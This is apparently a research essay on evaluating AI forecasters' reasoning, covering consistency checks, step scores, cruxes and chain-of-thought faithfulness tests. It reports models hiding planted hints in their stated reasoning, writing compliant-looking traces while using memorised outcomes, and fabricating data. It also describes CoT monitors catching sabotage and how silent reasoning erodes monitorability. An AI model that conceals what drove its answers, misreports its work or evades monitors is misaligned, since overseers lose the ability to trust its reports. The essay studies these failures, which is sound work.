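The usual argument that this is a mistake treats probabilities as prices. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) states the underlying assumption that someone who gives an event a probability of q should be willing to pay up to q for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A forecaster who gives a ceasefire 60% and no ceasefire 50% should then accept tickets on them at 0.60 and 0.50. The two tickets cost 1.10 and exactly one of them pays 1, so the forecaster loses 0.10 whatever happens. A set of bets that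 guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If the probabilities had added up to 90%, someone could buy both tickets from the forecaster for 0.90, and the forecaster would again lose 0.10. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) relies on the statistician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that forecasts allow no Dutch book if and only if a single probability distribution could have produced them all.

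Few forecasters would accept such bets, but inconsistency also worsens their Brier scores. If the ceasefire happens, the two forecasts score 0.16 and 0.25, a total of 0.41. If it doesn't, they total 0.61. Changing them to 55% and 45% would lower the total by 0.005 either way, to 0.405 or 0.605.

That gain is certain but tiny. If the true chance of a ceasefire is 10%, the corrected forecast of 55% is consistent with the 45%, but its expected Brier score is still about 0.20 worse than that of a 10% forecast. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme case, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No one can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, because avoiding one only requires forecasts that are consistent with one another.

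### Consistency and accuracy in language models

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistent models are also accurate. They started with 242 questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. GPT-4o then wrote related questions, such as the opposite of one question, or whether both or either of the events in two questions would happen. The researchers used a model to rate how relevant paired questions were to each other, so as to avoid combinations such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest, and another prompt to reject sets whose logic did not hold. The forecasting models answered each question separately.

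To measure a violation, the team imagined a market that uses the forecaster's probabilities as its opening prices and pays traders by the logarithmic score. The violation is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. For an event with probability a and its opposite with probability b, this is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Forecasts of 60% and 50% give about 0.01, which the team chose as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they give 0.057 because the logarithmic score penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

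The table shows how strongly violations correlated with Brier scores across the models. Since lower is better on both measures, a positive correlation means that more consistent models tended to be more accurate. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to a forecaster who always answers 50%.

| Check | What it requires | Platform questions | News questions | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
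| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | Passes |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 0.51 | 0.21 | Passes |
| Or | "A or B" fits the probabilities of A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 | Passes |
| Conditional | Chance of A × chance of B if A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 | Fails |
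| Two-step conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | Fails |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 | Passes seven |

The conditional checks were the most informative, perhaps because they are harder to pass without a coherent view of how events are related. The combined result is less impressive. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, also correlated with their Brier scores on the same two sets of questions, at 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the link between consistency and accuracy may therefore exist because more capable models are better at both. The consistency correlations come from only eight models, tested in a few configurations, and don't show which of a model's individual forecasts to trust. Training for accuracy can improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced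 its consistency violations.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models on stock returns. For each stock and day, they asked each model for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. One model gave 40.00% to one range of returns and 38.33% to the next, but 81.67% to the two ranges combined, instead of 78.33%. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for the most consistent model to 0.199 for the least, while Brier scores only ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91.

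Consistency also separated more pairs of models than accuracy did. The guaranteed profits differed significantly in 101 of the 105 pairs, compared with 32 for Brier scores. This is appealing because outcome scores can need hundreds of questions to separate forecasters. The test also doesn't need outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could run it on stock returns ten years away. But all the accuracy evidence comes from one narrow kind of question, and the outcomes may have been in some models' training data.

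Much of the inconsistency disappears when a model sees the related questions together. When Andrews and Sarkar asked their main model for all 14 probabilities in one prompt, the guaranteed profit fell close to zero. When Filbry and colleagues asked their questions in separate chats, they found violations in more than half of their scenarios for almost every model and rule. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4, a smaller Google model. In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to different outcomes of the same event, and most models did very well. A consistency check is therefore much harder to pass when the forecaster answers the questions separately. That is hard to arrange with people, because they remember their earlier answers.

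The check requires a few extra forecasts per question and can be run before the outcome is known. These forecasts take little computation for a model answering a single prompt but much more for a system that researches every question. Paleka and colleagues had to test one model on far fewer sets because it was expensive to run. A forecaster can also pass the check with arithmetic alone, by dividing the 60% and 50% by 1.1 without learning anything about the ceasefire.

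Making forecasts consistent with each other does not necessarily make them better. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to pass a check, the model became more consistent on that check, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, illustrate the difficulty with a candidate who is given a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction makes both 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, this makes the first forecast worse, though it was exactly right. The total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, but that doesn't help someone who needed only the first forecast.

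Yuan and colleagues addressed this by training a small model to read the forecasts and written reasoning for a group of related questions and revise the probabilities. This lowered the Brier score of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 by 9.3% and reduced violations by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.7%. A purely numerical adjustment removed every violation but improved accuracy by only 2.8%. The reasoning apparently contained information about which of the conflicting probabilities to believe.

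### Scoring the steps

A rationale sometimes contains enough numbers for a consistency check of its own. Suppose a forecaster writes that a bill has a 0.5 chance of leaving committee, a 0.6 chance of passing if it does, and a 0.9 chance of the president signing it if it passes. If the bill can become law only in this way, these steps imply

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27.

But the forecaster's final answer is 0.45. Checking only that the bill is no more likely to become law than to leave committee would miss the problem, because 0.45 is below 0.5. If 0.27 is right, the error adds (0.45 − 0.27)² = 0.032 to the expected Brier score. Multiplication can't show which number is wrong, because the forecaster may have judged the bill's overall chances well and underestimated one of the steps.

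An organiser can use outcomes to check the intermediate predictions, scoring each one when it resolves. In a forecast about a bill, for example, the later predictions are conditional on the earlier steps happening, so they are void if the bill never gets that far. This keeps the scoring proper, because the forecaster does best by stating the probability they would give if the bill reached that step.

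| What happens | Committee (0.5) | Passage (0.6) | Signature (0.9) | Final forecast (0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies in committee | 0.25 | Void | Void | 0.20 |
| Leaves committee, fails the vote | 0.25 | 0.36 | Void | 0.20 |
| Passes, but the president blocks it | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Becomes law | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The final forecast gets the same score however the bill fails, while the step scores show where the forecaster went wrong. One bill is little evidence, but over many bills the step scores can reveal errors that cancel out in the final forecast. Someone who gives the three steps 0.9, 0.3 and 1 also arrives at 0.27. If the original step probabilities are right, their final forecast is exactly right too, but their committee forecast scores (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 worse on average.

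Step scores are also more numerous and arrive earlier. If the original probabilities are right, 100 such bills would produce 100 scored committee forecasts, 50 passage forecasts and 30 signature forecasts, so the last step has the least evidence. An organiser also has to write criteria for and resolve each step, which multiplies the work.

A forecaster can pass the multiplication check by picking the final probability first and then choosing step probabilities that multiply to it. To justify 0.45, they could write 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95 without thinking about Congress at all. Scoring the steps would eventually expose this if the numbers are wrong, but forecasters who choose their own steps can add easy ones to improve their scores. The organiser could prevent this by choosing the steps.

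Splitting up questions can also improve the forecast itself. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found that an AI forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it broke questions into subquestions.

Some forecasts combine separate factors rather than a chain of events. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditForecast, a system that makes an AI agent start from a base probability, usually from a statistical model, and multiply its odds by a number for each factor. The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability, so a base probability of 20% has odds of 0.25. If one factor doubles the odds and another multiplies them by 0.8, the final odds are 0.4, which is a probability of 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%. With GPT-5.4, this method had a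 Brier score of 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compared with 0.134 when the same model searched the web and weighed the evidence in prose.

The structure also lets a checker examine each factor after the question resolves. For questions about stock prices, Cao and colleagues had an LLM judge reconstruct what happened between the forecast and the resolution. In the judge's assessment, 73% of the agent's factors pushed in the right direction and 66% had about the right size. The agent overstated factors more often than it understated them, and it included 74% of the important factors that it could have known about. For forecasts that resolved on April 22, the agent included an Iran ceasefire as a factor only about half the time, although the news was driving the market and often appeared in the agent's search summaries.

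These percentages are less reliable than step scores. Nobody can observe how much a ceasefire should have multiplied the odds, and the judge knew what had happened, which can cause outcome bias. Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent given the outcome. If an agent lists the same news under two headings, it will count that news twice even if its arithmetic is correct.

### Conditional forecasts and cruxes

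Many rationales contain no numbers for their steps but still claim that one event depends on another. Suppose a forecaster writes that an election this year depends on a ceasefire. An organiser can ask for three more probabilities: 40% for the ceasefire, say, 70% for the election if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The chance of an election should then be

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

A forecast of 60% would contradict these answers. If the forecaster instead gives the election 42% with a ceasefire and 40% without one, the ceasefire hardly matters to the forecast, whatever reasons the forecaster gave. This test of the stated reasons seems more useful than checking the sum rule, because violations of that rule correlated only weakly with Brier scores in Paleka and colleagues' two sets (0.20 and −0.11).

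An organiser can score only one of the two conditional forecasts, because the other condition never comes true. Forecasters may also misunderstand conditional questions. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood the idea of a conditional forecast.

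Even a perfect conditional forecast may not test the causal claim in a rationale. In Alexander's example, a bad economy in 2027 may be more likely if the Democrats win in 2026, because an already weak economy helps them win. The conditional forecast would be right, but it would not show that their victory harms the economy. To study the difference between conditional forecasts and causal claims, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

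Forecasters can also name a crux, a smaller question whose answer could change their conclusion. If they name it in advance, readers know what to watch for. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can name the right ones. Models forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times and each of 15 Metaculus questions about thirty times. A model then compared pairs of forecasts to find the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed.

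The cruxes that models named in advance overlapped with the actual disagreements between their forecasts less than randomly shuffled cruxes would. Before one basketball game, the model named as a crux whether free throws would be decisive. One point its forecasts actually disagreed on was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Missing information can't explain this result, because the model had the same scouting reports that the forecasts were based on.

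But disagreement between forecasts is an imperfect measure of a crux's importance. An airline's cash reserves may decide whether it goes bankrupt even if every forecast makes the same assumption about them. CruxBench, a benchmark that Reber and colleagues describe, measures importance more directly, by how far a prediction market moves when the crux resolves. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a time at random. A move from 50% to 57.5% conveys about 0.016 bits, so the market moved very little when the model's cruxes resolved.

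Both tests are hard to run, because one needs many forecasts of the same question and the other needs an active market and a crux that resolves before the main question does. A forecaster can also pass the market test by naming an obvious crux. For example, the result of the Senate's final vote on a bill will certainly move a market on whether the bill becomes law, but naming that vote shows no insight.

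### Checking facts and definitions

The simplest factual check is whether the sources exist and support the claims. A program can easily confirm that a link works, but the linked page may not support the claim. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that an agent built on Claude sometimes cited real web pages that had nothing to do with the topic. Experts' comments on that agent's work also included 48 complaints of fabricated data, nearly three times as many as for an agent built on OpenAI's o3. To catch such errors, a checker has to open each source and compare it with the claim.

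A checker should also compare the rationale with the question's resolution criteria. A forecaster can reason well about whether a company will go public and still be wrong about whether a confidential filing counts. This comparison is quick if the forecaster first restates the question in their own words.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) documents what can go wrong when AI forecasters read the news. Karkar and Chopra gave four models from 2025 the same 150 questions, with and without up to ten news snippets dated before each question was created. The news tended to improve forecasts about finance and sports but worsen those about entertainment and technology. The table shows the three main types of error they identified, with the probability a model gave to Yes.

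| Error | Question | Without news | With news | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency bias: giving the latest news too much weight | S&P 500 above 6,050 on June 13? | 34% | 54% | No |
| Rumour overweighting: treating speculation as fact | Tariffs on China above 150% by the end of June? | 12% | 42% | No |
| Definition drift: answering a different question | Will MATS applications open in March? | 58% | 35% | Yes |

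The clearest mistake is in the MATS example. The question was about an academic programme, but the news snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model changed its forecast to fit the wrong event. The model's restatement of the question already mentioned the trucking show, so a checker could have caught the error before anyone knew the answer.

The stock market example is much weaker. Without news, the model had to guess the index's current level. With news, it knew the index was near 6,000 and needed to rise by less than 1%. A forecast of 54% may have been reasonable, and calling it an error because the index fell short risks outcome bias. In the tariff example, Karkar and Chopra write that the news changed the model's answer to Yes, but in the trace they publish the model still answers No, though it gives Yes a much higher probability than it did without news. They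 also don't report how often each type of error occurred, so a checker can use their catalogue to decide which errors to look for, but not how often to expect them.

Careful checking takes time. Bosse and colleagues had an expert resolve 100 questions by hand with AI assistance, which took an average of 13 minutes per question. At that rate, their full set of 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours. Verifying every claim in a rationale would usually be more work than resolving one question. Their automated system resolved four of the 100 questions incorrectly, and one of its models tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source.

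Adding more AI checkers has limited benefit. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) lists the errors these systems make when deciding how questions resolved: they miss evidence, misjudge whether it is still current, and invent interpretations of the criteria. Sometimes all the models misread the same evidence in the same way, and when they discuss a case, one model's persuasive mistake can spread to others.

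A forecaster can pass all these factual checks by citing only safe facts. Someone who gives OpenAI a 90% chance of filing by the deadline could quote the criteria exactly and link to six accurate articles about the company's plans. A checker would have to know what the forecaster left out to object, such as how rarely companies of that size file so soon after the first reports.

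## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the forecast

A rationale can pass every check of its arithmetic and sources even if the forecaster wrote it to justify a number they already had. Someone might copy 10% from a prediction market and then look up how rarely large companies file for a share sale within ten weeks of the first press reports. A forecaster who derived 10% from that filing rate could write the same words, so researchers test where the number came from by changing what the forecaster sees.

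### Sound, supportive and faithful reasons

Reasoning is sound if its facts are right and its steps follow logically. It supports a forecast if someone who accepted it would reach roughly the same probability. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the forecast. The table shows four ways of answering the question about OpenAI's filing, assuming about 10% of comparable companies file in that time.

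| Where the number came from | What the rationale cites | Forecast | Sound | Supports the forecast | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past filings | Past filings | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The market price | Past filings | 10% | Yes | Yes | No |
| A baseless rumour | The rumour | 95% | No | Yes | Yes |
| A private tip | Past filings | 60% | Yes | No | No |

A grader who sees only the text and the number can't distinguish the first two rows. Text-quality scores measure soundness and support, and a forecaster who copied the price can do well on both. In Prophet Arena, for example, one of the LLM judge's five criteria is whether the reasoning matches the prediction. Yang and colleagues had people grade 170 of the same forecasts, and their average scores were within half a point of the judge's on a scale that goes up to 4. This agreement is good evidence that the judge recognises support,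 but it doesn't test faithfulness.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) defines faithfulness partly by a causal test, in which changing the justification should change the prediction accordingly. The definition also requires the reasoning to be correct. The rumour example shows why it helps to separate these requirements, since a forecaster can honestly report terrible reasons.

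Faithfulness matters most to a grader who wants to separate skill from luck. The forecaster who copied the market price may not know how to forecast a question without a market.

### How well people know their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

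Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of observers who had only heard about the situation, and the two were often very similar. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour mostly by applying common ideas about causes. Such an explanation is correct only when the common idea happens to fit. Forecasters who have taken a course on base rates have learned new reasons that sound respectable, and they might sincerely use them to explain a hunch.

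Other researchers compared the weights judges say they give to evidence with the weights inferred from their judgments. A judge makes predictions for many cases, and a regression estimates how much each piece of evidence moved those predictions. Suppose a political analyst says she weighs polls and the economy equally. If a typical improvement in the polls raises her forecasts by 16 points and a typical improvement in the economy raises them by 4, the inferred weights are 80% and 20%. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed such studies in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* and found that judges tend to overstate the weight they give to minor evidence and understate how much they rely on a few major items.

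This kind of regression can't separate the influence of polls from that of the economy if candidates with good polls usually also benefit from a good economy. People may also know more about their weights than they can put into numbers. In *A Note on the Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Research*, Reilly and Doherty (1989) showed people the revealed weights of many judges, and the participants picked out their own far more often than chance would predict.

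This work shows that a sincere forecaster can write an unfaithful rationale, but it did not measure how often tournament forecasters misreport their reasons, and choosing stockings is very different from researching a ceasefire for a week. An organiser could study this by randomly assigning forecasters to see different market prices and asking everyone to explain their answers. The results would show how much the price affected the group's forecasts, but not which forecasters it influenced.

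### Planting a hint

AI models are easier to test than people because a researcher can ask the same question twice without the model remembering the first time. In the standard test, the researcher asks a question, asks it again with a hint towards a particular answer, and keeps the cases in which the model switches to that answer. If a model switches on 40 questions and mentions the hint in its stated reasoning on 10 of them, its disclosure rate is 25%. Some switches happen by chance, so a careful researcher also estimates how often the model changes its answer when the question is repeated without a hint.

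*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) drew wide attention to the problem. In one test, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed these cues, and accuracy across 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The explanations for the wrong answers gave arguments about the content of the question. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations that supported the cued answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

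Those models had no special training in reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two that did, using six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The rate was below 20% for many individual hints. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so a grader who takes length as a sign of openness could be misled.

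*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an evaluation of 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, that found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. An organiser therefore needs to test the particular systems that enter, because a single figure for "AI reasoning" would be of little use.

Most hint tests use multiple-choice questions with known answers. In forecasting, the market price would be a natural hint. A tester could run a question once with a price of 30% and once with 50%. If the forecast moves by 15 points and neither trace mentions a price, the traces have left out an important influence. The test could show whether models copy market prices on ForecastBench, but it would miss any influence the tester didn't plant.

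### Taking evidence away

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested faithfulness directly, mainly on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that reads news articles and gives a short answer with the probability that it is right. For each of 354 questions, they removed one article at a time, averaged the model's probability over three runs, and compared this with the average for the complete set of articles.

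They also measured how much removing an article changed the wording of the traces. Since a model words its reasoning differently every time, they first measured how much traces from the same prompt differed. They counted the removal as changing the reasoning only if the new traces differed from the originals by more than that.

The probability moved by more than five points in 460 of the 1,303 cases. In 107 of those, or 23%, the wording showed no change beyond the usual variation. Across all cases, changes in the forecast and in the reasoning had a correlation of only 0.22.

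The 23% figure is rough. A measure of overall wording might miss the change when a trace drops its only mention of a decisive article but keeps nearly all its other words. Some of the five-point moves may also have been chance. If repeated answers to one prompt had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, two averages of three runs would differ by more than five points about 35% of the time, as often as the forecasts moved in the experiment.

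Adding false evidence produced a very different result. The team had Claude Sonnet 4 write a misleading article for each of 489 questions. The forecaster followed the fake article and cited it on 81% of the questions, and mentioned it but did not follow it on another 15%. On just 12 questions, it followed the article without citing it in any of its three traces. The forecasts in this test were mostly faithful to their stated reasons, but they were badly reasoned because the forecaster treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence.

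The results may differ from those of the hint tests because an article is legitimate evidence that a forecaster should discuss, while an answer hidden in metadata looks like something the model should not have used. If so, a model's openness about its articles is weak evidence that it would disclose an answer it had found by accident.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model's answer was correct. When the team added or removed an article, the probe's estimate and the stated probability moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and 79% of the time in the 107 cases where the reasoning had not visibly changed. The probe apparently detects changes that don't appear in the written reasoning, although a chance difference between runs could also move both the estimate and the stated probability. The probe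 can't identify which reason was responsible, and it requires access to the model's internals. Goodfire, one of the two companies behind the study, specialises in this kind of analysis and has a commercial interest in its success.

Another test measures how much of the forecast exists before the reasoning starts. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut reasoning traces short to see whether the model would already give its final answer. Sarfati and colleagues gave a larger version of the forecaster an empty trace and made it answer immediately. This answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% in two other sets. Reasoning barely changed the model's confidence, and it raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set.

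So the model mostly didn't need the written reasoning to reach its answer, but that reasoning may still be faithful. The model may weigh the articles internally and then write down what it weighed. A person who has forecast hundreds of company filings may think "about 10%" immediately and then correctly explain that such filings are rare.

Removal tests can also miss reasons that did matter. If a forecaster has two good reasons to expect no filing, removing either one may leave the probability unchanged. Testers should therefore remove reasons together as well as one at a time, and repeat each version enough times to tell a real shift from noise. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of five points, a tester needs about 16 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift.

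### Telling a model to forget the outcome

Researchers can remove an article from a prompt, but they can't easily remove what a model learned in training. They often test AI forecasters on questions that have already resolved, to avoid waiting for new ones, so the model may have already learned the outcomes. Some try to prevent the model from using this knowledge by instructing it to use only what was known on an earlier date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works.

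The researchers gave nine models resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments. The 201 old questions were selected to have resolved before any model's training data ended, and the 276 new ones after all the models' data had ended. The researchers instructed the models to use only information from before January 1, 2023, which was earlier than any of the resolutions. Each model answered three times in each condition, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. If a model could set aside what it knew about later events, its Brier scores should have been about the same on old and new questions, provided the questions were equally hard.

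The models did much better on the old questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap. It worked best for business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst for politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that models memorize elections and wars more firmly because the training data covers them so heavily.

The team then used GPT-4o to test whether the leak could be detected from the traces. One check looked for contradictions, mathematical errors and conclusions that didn't match the reasoning, and the other looked for references to anything after the cutoff date. For each check, human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36 traces. The reasoning models in the table are GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

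| With the instruction to ignore later knowledge | Three reasoning models | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that were logically consistent | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| Traces with no reference to later events | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Brier gap, reasoning step by step | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Brier gap, answering directly | 0.086 | 0.064 |

The gap is the average score on new questions minus the average on old ones, so a larger gap is a stronger sign of leaked knowledge. The reasoning models had cleaner traces but a larger gap, so a grader who used the traces to decide which models had followed the instruction would have chosen wrongly.

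Li and colleagues address the possibility that the new questions may simply have been harder by comparing two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell after GPT-5.1's training data ended but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. On these questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2 was not the better forecaster in general, since it scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21 on questions whose answers neither model could have known. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in January 2025.

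Human forecasts support the same conclusion. The Metaculus community's predictions from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the old questions and 0.243 on the new ones, a difference of 0.011. Li and colleagues compare this with a gap of about 0.13 for the models. That figure seems too large for forecasts made under the instruction, since the gaps in the table average between 0.07 and 0.08 across the nine models. Even this smaller gap is more than six times the human one.

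The paper gives two cutoff dates for DeepSeek-V3.2, a month apart, and its main text doesn't give the number of questions in the comparison with GPT-5.1. One of its examples of a question whose answer the model could not have known concerns a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon, which began in November 2024, two months before the stated cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These problems don't account for the overall result, because several kinds of comparison agree, but the exact size of the leak is uncertain.

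Li and colleagues found that forecasts can benefit from leaked knowledge even when their reasoning traces are clean. They conjecture that reinforcement learning rewards models both for following instructions and for being right, and so teaches them to write compliant reasoning that leads to the answer they remember. The experiment can't test this because it compared finished models and didn't vary their training. The three reasoning models include some of the strongest in the group, and may simply have remembered more about past events. The difference between the groups could also depend heavily on which models the team picked, since it compared only three reasoning models with six others.

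Knowledge of the outcome can leak into a forecast without anything like deliberate concealment. Baron and Hershey's students let outcomes influence their ratings even when they thought they shouldn't, and a model trained on accounts of how a war developed may likewise treat certain base rates as more relevant. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, although its trace offered 10% to 20% as a rough historical anchor. The lower number may reflect knowledge of the outcome, or a judgment that this war was harder to settle than most. A forecaster with no knowledge of 2023 could easily have given the same answer.

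The test therefore works for a model's record over many questions, but it can't prove that a single forecast came from something other than its stated reasons. The safest course for an organiser is to follow Li and colleagues' recommendation and use only questions that resolve after every model's training data ends.

### Changing the stated reasons

The most direct test of a stated reason is to rewrite it and see whether the forecast changes to match. *TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a system that joins a language model to a numerical forecasting model to predict quantities such as solar output, electricity demand and traffic. The language model reads the past data and a description of an event, such as a heatwave, then writes a reasoning trace. The trace ends with an instruction that specifies the timing, direction, shape and strength of the event's effect.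 The numerical model then produces the forecast, using the language model's internal state as an input.

In their first test, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score from 1 to 5 how well each trace supported the system's own forecast. GPT-5.4 then scored the same trace against a forecast for a randomly chosen case.

| Task | Trace with its own output | Trace with a random output |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 3.26 | 2.53 |
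| Answering questions about past data | 4.72 | 1.45 |

The random pairing is a useful control that most studies of LLM judges lack. Without it, 3.26 might look like respectable support, but randomly paired traces scored 2.53, so the traces were only moderately specific to their forecasts. Many forecasts probably resemble one another, since electricity demand rises and falls every day whatever the event. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the judge's scores with human ones.

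A trace written after the fact could easily pass this test, as they acknowledge. For forecasting, they therefore wrote five versions of the instruction's statement of how strong the effect would be, from weakest to strongest, and generated a new forecast with each. The instruction clearly influenced the forecast, which moved in the stated direction 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rank correlation between stated strength and forecast was 0.74.

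The result is less surprising because the system's designers built it to feed the language model's state into the forecast. An ordinary LLM has no such separate link between its reasons and its forecast. The edit also changed only the final instruction, so the paragraphs before it, which explain why a heatwave should raise demand by a given amount, might have had no effect on the forecast. A complete test would edit those paragraphs too and check whether both the instruction and the forecast changed.

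For questions about past data, Zhang and colleagues used a weaker argument. Support was lower when the system's answer was wrong (4.43) than when it was right (4.90), and they reason that justifications written after the fact would support both equally well. But a wrong answer is usually harder to justify, so justifications written after the fact could show the same gap.

### What incomplete reasoning can still reveal

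A trace can leave out important causes and still be worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that people and programs detect misbehaviour by AI agents better when they can read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and that longer traces are generally more revealing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra caught 54% of sabotage cases when it saw only an agent's actions and 99% when it also saw the agent's reasoning, with false alarms held to 1.5% in both cases.

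Sabotage often takes planning, so it may be easier to spot in a reasoning trace than the real source of a probability. But there is some evidence from forecasting itself, where written reasoning helped Yuan and colleagues' model reconcile contradictory forecasts. That reasoning could have helped whether or not it had produced the probabilities.

Incomplete traces are much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. Suppose that a model relies on a leaked outcome in 20% of its forecasts, and that its trace mentions the leak in a quarter of those cases and never otherwise. A trace that mentions a leak settles the matter. A trace that doesn't mention one lowers the chance of a leak only from 20% to

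(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 16%.

In the simulated-ignorance study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to reason as if it were January 1, 2023, and asked whether a new country would join NATO that year. It gave a probability of 100% and wrote in its trace that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified a new member, information that was not available on that date. An organiser who finds such a passage can discard the forecast without knowing how faithful the model's traces usually are.

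Future traces may contain fewer such passages, because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this for problems that take the students about 6 minutes. At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models get better at unwritten reasoning as they get better at predicting text.

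Nobody has worked out how those minutes of mathematics translate to forecasting questions. But many tournament forecasts take a person less than 40 minutes, so a model may be able to settle on a probability before it writes anything. The tests that change the evidence and measure how the forecast moves would still work on such a model, because they don't require a complete trace.

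## Rewarding reasoning when training AI forecasters

Developers can use reasoning grades to train AI forecasters as well as to evaluate them. People in the Good Judgment Project's accountability experiment could respond to their process scores however they liked. Training changes a model more directly, by making whatever earned a reward more likely to appear again.

### How reinforcement learning works

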